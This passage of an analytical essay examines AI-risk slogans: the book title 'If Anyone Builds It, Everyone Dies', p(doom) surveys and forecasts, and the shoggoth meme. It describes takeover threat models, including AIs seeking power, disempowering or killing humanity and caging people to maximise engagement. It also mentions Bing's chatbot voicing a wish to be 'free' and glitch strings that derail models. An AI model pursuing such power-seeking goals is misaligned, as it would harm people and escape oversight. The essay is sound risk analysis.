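The title gives no reason why Q should follow from P. A newcomer would gather that "it" could overpower humanity, so the title keeps step 4, but would not learn why a system would have the wrong goal or why that goal would lead it to kill. Those reasons are in the book. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that Yudkowsky and Soares devote most of their effort to showing that AI systems will end up with goals that conflict with people's. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans use contraception and join celibate orders.

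*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, which the book calls a toy example, Mink becomes superintelligent and keeps people in cages, where they have to chat and express delight all day. The book then adds complications. Mink might prefer artificial partners to real people, as some men prefer cartoon women, and kill everyone. Certain strings of nonsense might satisfy it more than conversation does, much as opioids affect people. It might even like angry partners best. Mink makes the same point as the paperclip maximizer but is harder to misread, because its makers' instruction is sensible and its final goal has less to do with that instruction in each version.

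### Defence and criticism of the title

Yudkowsky expected the title to put some readers off. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes him as saying that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that somebody has to say what is happening and see how the world responds. Alexander reports that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, similarly think the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a clear one. Alexander, whose own estimate of the risk is below 25%, notes that moderates and radicals each believe their own position and also happen to think it makes the better publicity.

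In *The title is reasonable*, Ray Arnold (2025) answered people who accused Yudkowsky and Soares of exaggerating. He pointed out that they plainly believe the title, so it isn't dishonest, and argued that the claim is narrower than it looks. In his reading, "it" is an AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity, built with methods like today's, which grow a system through a training process that nobody fully understands. The claim does not include a date. Someone can also accept it and still expect scientists to learn how to look inside these systems and predict their behaviour, because that would be a different way of building them.

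Arnold's version is easier to defend, but hardly anyone would infer it from the title. A commenter on his post called it a motte and bailey, the tactic of promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The commenter thought the title was clearly meant to say that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Another commenter thought the confusion came from the word "it". Many readers take "it" to mean any superintelligence, and they still want an argument that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. If "it" is defined as an AI that could do so, the title assumes step 4 and claims only that such an AI would want to defeat humanity.

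Some people who also worry about AI takeover dispute the words "everyone" and "dies". Soares sees some chance of survival, but he uses the words because he thinks survival is unlikely and because he counts some strange outcomes as death. For example, an AI might replace people with creatures that resemble them as dogs resemble wolves, or keep digital copies of people to sell to aliens. He is comfortable describing these outcomes to a general audience as "we'd die", particularly in a short title. A commenter replied that in most cases of AI takeover some humans would probably stay alive in the ordinary sense, and put the chance of complete extinction after a takeover at about 30%. The commenter still expected a takeover to kill most people and destroy most of the future's potential value.

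Others were more bothered by the missing "probably". Alexander guesses that the institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95% to 99%. A commenter on Arnold's post, apparently the researcher Neel Nanda, thought a figure above 98% unreasonable for something so uncertain, but considered more than 20% easy to defend and high enough to justify many of the same conclusions. He worried that so much confidence would lead thoughtful readers to reject the whole argument. Soares has complained that this criticism is lopsided. He finds it odd that people who give a 25% chance of everyone dying would call him overconfident without adding that the world would be better off if everyone stopped. Arnold is less certain than the authors, and said he would like to see somebody argue publicly for "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know".

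*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the book's statement that its title is not hyperbole. It replies that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and finds "unexamined premises" and thought experiments instead. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the same complaint. It expected a book with this title to be full of evidence, but found parables in nearly every chapter, one part out of three devoted to a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and no clear list of premises to attack. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by someone who had looked forward to a clear explanation of why experts are worried, and did not find it.

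Press reviews were often warmer. According to the Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anjana Ahuja called the book "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible", and Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible.

A title has no room for evidence, but one as certain as this raises the standard the book has to meet. The comparison with evolution shows that a process can optimize for one thing and produce minds that want another. "Everyone dies" also requires that training usually does this and that the difference is usually fatal, which the comparison does not show. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) is easier to support because it presents loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, which leaves room for exceptions.

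### The three compared

In the table, the listener is assumed to be a newcomer who hears the full atoms sentence, the paperclip story in the form "an AI with the job of making paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips", and the 2025 title without its subtitle. A step can count as kept even if the slogan gives no reason to believe it.

| Step | Atoms sentence | Paperclip maximizer | 2025 title |
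|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Dropped | Partly kept, as a bad instruction | Dropped |
| 2. Orthogonality | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| 3. Instrumental convergence | Partly kept (resources only) | Partly kept (resources only) | Dropped |
| 4. Capability | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Added | Human bodies as useful material; an AI with no concern at all for people | A single absurd goal; a mistake that sounds easy to avoid | Certainty; death for everyone; a choice not to build |

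The paperclip story does best because it is a story, with an agent, a goal and a result, so a newcomer can see what the goal leads to. Some tellings convey more than the table suggests. In Bostrom's version, the AI resists changes to its goal, and a newcomer who hears that part could also state most of the rest of step 3. The comedy makes the story easy to remember, but it also leads many people to hear it as a joke about a stupid machine. The LessWrong entry has to explain that the behaviour only looks like "super-stupidity" by human standards.

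A newcomer could learn from the three slogans that a powerful AI might want something worthless, take what it needed and kill everyone, but not why careful developers who had asked for something sensible should expect to get such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on that question, and the argument over whether an AI might care slightly about people also depends on the answer.

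## p(doom): what the number leaves out and how far it can be trusted

Some critics of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought it should include the word "probably". People who state a p(doom) go further and put a percentage on the catastrophe. In probability theory p(X) means the probability of X, so the notation makes the figure look calculated, although most people who give one are reporting a judgement. A newcomer who hears "my p(doom) is 10%" learns roughly how worried the speaker is, but not what kind of catastrophe the speaker has in mind or any of the four steps of the standard argument.

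The Canadian newspaper L'Express, drawing on a 2023 *New York Times* article, reports that a Boston programmer first used the term p(doom) in 2009 and that Yudkowsky later made it popular. The programmer, Tim Tyler, says he coined it on LessWrong. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the term reached a much larger public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger named an event and a deadline, but many people who state a p(doom) give neither.

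### One person, six answers

"Doom" covers events of very different sizes. For some people it means that every human dies. Others also count a permanent loss of control that people survive, as the conclusion of the standard argument does. "Catastrophe" can mean something far smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and gave more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a financial crash could cost $100 billion without killing anybody, so this 10% measures something very different from Hubinger's.

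A p(doom) estimate may be for doom within ten years, by the end of the century, or with no deadline. It may also be conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith think such machines are impossible, so they would have to put the overall risk from them near zero, but readers could not infer from that what they would expect to happen if they were wrong.

These gaps can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that one person holds the following beliefs:

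- The chance that somebody builds a superintelligence is 50% within ten years and 80% by the end of the century.
- If somebody builds one, there is a 10% chance of human extinction and a further 15% chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

If we also assume that any harm follows at once, the probability of a catastrophe by some date is the probability that somebody builds the system by that date, multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe if they do. For extinction this gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% within ten years and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% this century. If the person counts disempowerment as doom too, the figure for the century is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. If the person also assumes that somebody builds the system, the figure is 25%. The table includes the two remaining combinations.

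| What "doom" means | Within ten years | This century | If somebody builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 12.5% | 20% | 25% |

All six figures are honest answers to the question "what is your p(doom)?", so someone who says 5% on Monday and 25% on Tuesday may not have changed their mind. Two people can also give the same answer and expect different disasters. A second person might be sure that somebody will build a superintelligence this century, and expect a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of disempowerment. Both people can say "10%", but the person in the table means extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence, and the second person means either outcome this century. If either outcome happens, the second person expects humanity to survive nine times out of ten, while the person in the table expects it to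 survive six times out of ten.

The example is simpler than most people's real views. If a takeover came twenty years after the system was built, both ten-year figures would fall to zero, while the right-hand column would stay the same. In the example, the system is also equally likely to cause a catastrophe whenever it is built. People who want developers to slow down usually think a later system would be safer, so for them the right-hand column would need a date as well.

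A bare percentage also leaves out what the person giving it assumes will be done about the risk. The 272 experts gave a second set of answers for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", in which only five of the 24 risks still had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Someone who expects governments to pass strict laws may therefore state a low p(doom) and still think that AI would be very dangerous without them, so their low figure is not a reason not to pass the laws.

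People usually compare p(doom) estimates that measure different things. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the three researchers' estimates are more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no deadline, and 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI. The 70% may not be the most pessimistic of the three, because it assumes no regulation. A researcher who thought regulation likely could give that figure and still have a much lower overall estimate.

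### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on these questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers it received in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. The general question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. The often-quoted mean of 14.4% comes from a version limited to the next 100 years, which also had a median of 5%.

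A deadline should lower the estimate if it changes it at all, but the version with one came out only slightly lower. Perhaps most respondents expect any such disaster to happen within a century, or perhaps many gave a general impression of the danger without adjusting it to the exact question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey treats the similarity as a strength, because the survey raised the subject in two different ways, across four precise questions, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. That is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result, though all four questions asked about much the same event.

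AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median had doubled in a little over a year, while the mean had risen about two points from 16.2%. Starting from 14.4% instead would make the rise in the mean look almost twice as large.

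The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it sounds. Across the three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had, the median would have been below 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, it could easily have been 5% again. The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures, and one answer of 90% adds as much to a mean as ninety answers of 1%. The political commentator Richard Hanania points to the spread of answers. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave between 25% and 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such figures.

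The results also depend on who replied. For the later survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it used 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. According to the FAQ on the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so the questions on extinction did not drive many people away. But this doesn't account for the roughly 90% who never replied to the later survey, and who may be less interested in the subject than those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing the 2023 survey's question in terms of extinction itself promotes a particular view of AI.

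Respondents to the later survey also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts' researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. If answers to two such similar questions can be 56 years apart, then answers about what AI will do by a certain date can't be very exact either.

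Who is asked matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question, from people surveyed before a talk on the subject at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, the question had the word "unimpeded" added in brackets, and respondents picked a range instead of writing a number, so several things besides opinion could explain the difference. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, 59 participants gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance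 of extinction at about a coin toss. The organisers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers to answer AI Impacts' survey question with a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation. The 10% in the title matches the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. The models' p(doom) shouldn't count as a second opinion, though, because they learned from text in which people discuss these surveys, and may simply be repeating a number that appeared there many times.

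### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A survey takes a few minutes, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants read background material, explained their reasoning in writing and debated in teams. They could earn money for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting what the others would say.

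The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table shows their medians for extinction caused by AI, with the answers of a separate sample of the public.

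| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100. The estimates within each group differed far more than the two medians did. Even excluding those who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates were between one in a thousand and near certainty.

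Months of argument hardly changed this. The institute had offered money for persuasion, but it reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and waiting a week or more for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. The same participant said that most other people's notes seemed hastily written and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Neither group was a neutral sample of the people who might know. About half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9% of the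 superforecasters.

The superforecasters' record is for short-term questions whose answers can be checked, so it is a limited reason to trust their long-term estimates. A later study of the same tournament found that the experts' accuracy on short-term questions had no meaningful relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. The people most and least worried about AI made similar predictions for the next few years, so checking those predictions can't show which of them is right about 2100. The institute did find that people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. This is a reason to lean towards the lower figures, though that skill may not carry over to predicting AI risk. A commenter on the announcement observed that some groups with excellent records in other forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

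The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, and the superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) by 2050. This must explain some of their low estimate for extinction, but not much of it. Dividing their 0.03% estimate by 0.2 gives 0.15%, which is roughly the chance of extinction by 2050 that they implied if AGI arrived by then. That is still about a seventh of the AI experts' overall estimate for the same year. The remaining difference concerns what would happen after somebody built AGI.

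### Percentages and odds

The institute also tested how much the public's answers depended on the format. People who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

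The 2% estimate makes AI extinction about twice as likely as dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. The 1 in 30 million estimate makes it about a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president of the United States, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 10 million. Hardly anyone could hold both views of AI at once. It seems more likely that most of the people surveyed had no estimate before they were asked, and took their idea of a reasonable number from how the question was phrased.

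The effect has two possible explanations, and the test can't separate them. One is that people mostly see percentages used for events like elections and rain, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, so they may think of 1% as the lowest sensible answer. They see odds used for lotteries and lightning. The other is that the group that gave odds had just read a list of very unlikely events, which could have lowered its answers in any format. A commenter on the announcement suggested a fairer test, in which both groups would see a list of examples and only the format would differ.

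An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for experts, who mostly had views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to thinking about probability. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, rather than the public's 600,000, their 3% would still become 1 in 330,000. AI Impacts asks researchers for percentages, so the same doubt applies to its median of 10%. Nobody has run the test on AI researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown, and there may be none.

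### The case against using the numbers for policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take this kind of doubt much further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction to the essay, which they reposted in 2026, they write that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises another of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects. They don't object to forecasts of AI risk as an academic exercise, only to governments acting on them.

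Narayanan and Kapoor start by asking what readers would do if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence, because the number alone is no reason to believe the prediction. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, particularly if the restrictions hurt some people more than others. They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the companies and researchers who use such models. If the only reason for the ban was a forecaster's number, the forecaster would have to be able to justify that number to a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to do this, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

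An inductive estimate uses past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even these have reference classes. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, had never happened, but it belonged among failed negotiations and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that finding a reference class for human extinction from AI is far harder still. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these helps predict whether somebody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

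A deductive estimate uses a theory of how the event comes about. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out everything about the man's search except which plaster bust contains a hidden jewel. Astronomers can likewise estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid impact because asteroids follow known physical laws. We have no comparable theory of how AI systems, companies and governments will behave over the next century.

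That leaves subjective estimates, which express a person's judgement. Everyone is entitled to one, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a sceptic to accept somebody else's. The usual reason to trust a forecaster's judgement is a good record, which is very hard to establish for rare events. To check whether a forecaster's "1%" should have been "0.1%", someone would have to follow hundreds of such forecasts and count how many came true. No such count will ever exist for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If people are still here in 2036, the evidence favours the more optimistic forecaster by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, because that forecaster gave survival a 99.9% chance and the other gave it 90%.

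This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement. It is a weaker reason for governments to set the question aside, because the same objections apply to low figures. If no reference class supports 10%, none supports 0.1% either. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and nobody thinks they should. But that too is a judgement that the chance is small, made without a validated model. A government that passes no law on AI risk has in effect acted on a low estimate.

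### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith gave numbers in his 2021 report because he thought that words such as "plausible" and "significant" were worse. Two people can agree that there is a significant risk when one of them means 1% and the other means 40%, and neither will notice. He also did what people who state a p(doom) seldom do, and published the figure for each of his six premises, all for the period up to 2070:

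1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own situation: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems that people use then do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
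5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six estimates gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. A newcomer who read the list could state most of the standard argument. The third estimate concerns step 1 (goals), the fourth draws on step 3 (instrumental convergence), and the fifth is step 4 (capability).

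The list also shows which conditions the estimate depends on. For a reader who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070, the first figure becomes 100% and the result rises to about 8%. The reader can change that figure and keep the others, which is not possible with a bare p(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that a chain of six guesses is still a guess. Small changes in each estimate can greatly change the result. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points, and the last one to 100%, gives almost 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could confidently say which set of estimates is more reasonable, and Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% is near the top of this range. Long chains also tend to produce small answers because people are reluctant to call any single step certain. For example, ten steps at 80% each give 11%.

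People still disagree when the event and the deadline are spelled out. In 2021 Thorstad put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. The difference comes from disagreement over the argument itself, including Thorstad's doubts about step 3, and not from the ambiguity of "doom".

Whether the disagreement matters for policy depends on how large it is. One of Hanania's readers, answering his question about experts, said that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk call for much the same response. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk. In a population of eight billion, it would avoid 16 million expected deaths if the risk is 2%, and 160 million if it is 20%. Either figure would justify a very expensive law. On Thorstad's estimate, the same law would save 160 expected lives, leaving aside people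 not yet born, and many ordinary safety rules would do better. Officials therefore have to decide whether the worriers or the sceptics have the better case, which means examining the steps in the argument, but they don't need to choose between 2% and 20%. They also need to know how much a given law would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

### Whether to keep using the term

Some of the people most worried about extinction also want to drop the term "p(doom)". They argue that it fails to persuade, because opponents can dismiss it as a made-up number and the conversation then turns into a quarrel about what probability means. Most people have never studied the notation, and its unfamiliarity makes a strange claim harder to accept. Campaigners convinced much of the world that nuclear war and climate change were dangerous without asking everyone for a percentage. Another worry is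 that a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which gives people a reason other than evidence for stating one and makes it easier for opponents to dismiss "doomers" as a single group. These critics advise naming the exact event when talking to someone used to probabilities, and otherwise saying in plain words that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology.

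"I'm worried about AI risk" is arguably no less vague than "my p(doom) is 50%", because it conveys the worry but not its size. Carlsmith was trying to avoid such vague wording. Giving one figure for the chance that somebody builds AGI and another for the chance of doom if they do would remove one of the ambiguities in the worked example, but doom would still be undefined and the figures would still be guesses.

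The economist Tim Harford (2026) writes in the *Financial Times* that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make a better decision. He adds that even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. His example is a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who recently called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI, and suspects it may be a way to avoid one.

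Harford's column describes an alternative that deals with some of these objections. Tetlock held experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and their accuracy might show something about the forecasts of larger ones. AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

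Because AIRO defines its event and its dates, its forecasts can contradict other people's. Its forecasters put the chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of the population by 2050 at under 5%, so their chance of extinction by then must also be under 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by about 2036 at more than 10%, so he and AIRO's forecasters can't both be right. If they had given only undefined p(doom)s of 10% and 5%, we couldn't tell whether they disagreed.

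This doesn't show that AIRO is closer to the truth. Its forecasters are AI systems, and like the 241 language models, they may partly be repeating what people have written. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes also applies to the step from small losses to large ones. A forecaster could be right year after year about accidents that kill a thousand people and still be wrong about a takeover, if the takeover depended on an ability that no AI system had when the accidents happened.

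## How the slogans spread and changed meaning

Whoever first shortens an argument into a slogan decides what it keeps, drops and adds, but anyone who copies the slogan can change it again. Such changes to the shoggoth with a smiley face are well recorded because people posted many copies publicly on Twitter (now X). Goujon and Ricci searched X for posts that contained "shoggoth", or the misspelling "shogoth", together with a term such as "AI", "RLHF" or "reinforcement". The search returned 2,520 posts, of which 1,271 remained after they cleaned the data. These posts dated from February 2014 to January 2024 and included 630 images. Goujon and Ricci also read press articles, blogs and forum discussions.

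### Belonging and teaching

Goujon and Ricci distinguish two uses of the analogy. One, which they call "letting-know", shows that the poster belongs to a community that follows news about language models, reads sites such as LessWrong and enjoys the same jokes. Outsiders see only two crudely drawn monsters under some acronyms. Goujon and Ricci compare the drawing to a shibboleth, the Hebrew word that the Gileadites in the Bible used to identify Ephraimites by their pronunciation.

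"Knowing-how" means using the analogy to explain how language models work. The main example is the February 2023 version, which labels each stage of training. The two uses roughly correspond to a pointer and a summary. A drawing that shows membership works partly because some people don't understand it, but a drawing used for teaching has to be understood.

The number of posts about the Shoggoth meme rose quickly from February 2023 and then gradually declined, apart from a short revival when the *New York Times* wrote about it. As the meme spread, some people used the mask in jokes unrelated to AI safety. In the "Shoggoth girlfriend" jokes, a woman's attentive manner is a mask over a manipulative creature, so the mask now clearly hides a deceiver. Other people compared RLHF to growing up shy or neurodivergent and learning to mask around others. That version shifts the viewer's sympathy to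 the creature.

Well-known people also shared the shoggoth meme, including Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team. Musk's picture, which he later deleted, came from the image generator Midjourney and showed a greenish monster half covered by a sentence that resembled a chatbot's polite refusal. The joke seems to be about chatbots that decline requests, which is a complaint about the mask rather than what it covers.

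The study's search words did not include "GPT", "ChatGPT" or "LLM", so it counted a post that called ChatGPT a shoggoth only if the post also contained a word such as "AI". Goujon and Ricci treat @TetraspaceWest's coloured version as the source of many later ones, but its caption, as they quote it, contains none of the search words. The search would usually have missed posts that showed the picture without naming the monster, as well as private chats.

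The study also counts posts without measuring what readers understood. Goujon and Ricci identified the two uses by reading closely, so their figures don't show whether teaching became more common than joking. They argue that each use encourages the other, since puzzling jokes make outsiders ask questions and the answers give insiders new material. This is plausible and fits the timeline, but a rise and fall in the number of posts doesn't show what caused either.

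### From X to the newspapers

In early March 2023, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who was then on OpenAI's board, posted a series of messages about the labelled drawing. She explained the three training stages and then the joke about the cherry. The series drew nearly 700,000 views, and podcasts and blogs about RLHF picked up the labelled drawing. Four days after Toner's posts, an anonymous user created a Know Your Meme page for the drawing, which listed twenty versions. The labelled drawing now came with written explanations, so newcomers could learn something from it that only insiders could have learned from the first version.

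Kevin Roose's article in the *New York Times* followed on 30 May. Its headline called the shoggoth "an octopus-like creature" that had come to symbolize the state of AI, though the drawing was about one model and one training method. In the excerpts that O'Toole copied out, Roose describes Lovecraft's monsters as blobs of black goo covered in tentacles and eyes. The tentacles owe more to the drawing, which had begun to change how people described the monsters, than to the novel. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) also puts tentacles in its account of the novel.

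People also began to use the monster to describe their experiences with chatbots. Farrell and Shalizi recount that when a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Lambert calls this a second branch of the lore, in which people treat any lapse in the assistant's character as a view of what is underneath. He also includes in it the discovery that odd strings of text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" made models give bizarre answers. This use makes the creature less alien, since a wish to be free is easy to understand and common among robots in films.

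Sellers put the shoggoth on stickers, clothes, mugs and badges, and made soft toys of it. Goujon and Ricci think the publicity probably tamed both the look and the meaning of the analogy. A soft toy may still remind its owner of the whole discussion, but it isn't very frightening, and a visitor who doesn't know the meme can't learn anything about training from it.

### Markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths

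Farrell and Shalizi wrote their essay for the *Economist* in June 2023. They accept that a language model is a shoggoth, but claim that it belongs to a family of monsters that people have lived with for a long time. The longer version, by Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, begins with small traditional societies, where people dealt mostly with others they knew. Such ties can't organise millions of strangers, and modern societies came to rely on impersonal systems instead:

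- In a market, a company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, because the price tells it what it needs.
- A bureaucracy fits complicated lives into a few categories, which lets officials tax and organise people they have never met.
- A large democracy turns the views of millions of citizens into something called "the public", partly through opinion polls.

Each system condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold, and loses detail as it does so. It can wear a friendly face and still look monstrous to someone who loses a job to economic change or is put in the wrong official category. On this view, a language model likewise condenses text and loses detail. Shalizi's own summary, *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), compares the model to a library catalogue rather than an individual mind.

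Farrell's version keeps @TetraspaceWest's idea that people can't comprehend the thing, and it is close to @lovetheusers' idea that what we see in it is ourselves. It drops the hidden creature, since Farrell denies that any of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. But he borrows Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as having "an implacable drive" to expand and draw in more of the world. That description is closer to step 3 (instrumental convergence) than anything in the drawing is.

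Farrell takes the meme's lesson to be that language models are untrustworthy servants that might devour us. That idea comes from the revolt in the novel, not from the picture. He answers that machine-learning systems won't "rise up in anger" any more than markets have. This doesn't answer the standard argument, which doesn't involve anger. It also applies less well to the agents that companies have since built to carry out long tasks than to a program that condenses text.

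By 2026 Lambert, who teaches these training methods, thought the meme was in many ways "stronger than ever", but less about RLHF than about how little people understand the models. He mentioned the growth of reinforcement learning in particular. His reading is close to the meaning @TetraspaceWest gave the drawing in 2023, except that the "+ RLHF" label matters less. The narrower claim that one training stage supplies a thin mask could become outdated when companies changed their methods, while "we don't understand these things" fits almost any method.

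### p(doom) as small talk

The term p(doom) changed in a similar way in social settings. In late 2023 Fast Company described it as a half-serious inside joke from tech message boards that had reached the mainstream. It quoted Roose, who had been to two technology events that year where a stranger asked for his p(doom) as casually as if asking the way to the bathroom. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Roose that the term came up at almost every dinner.

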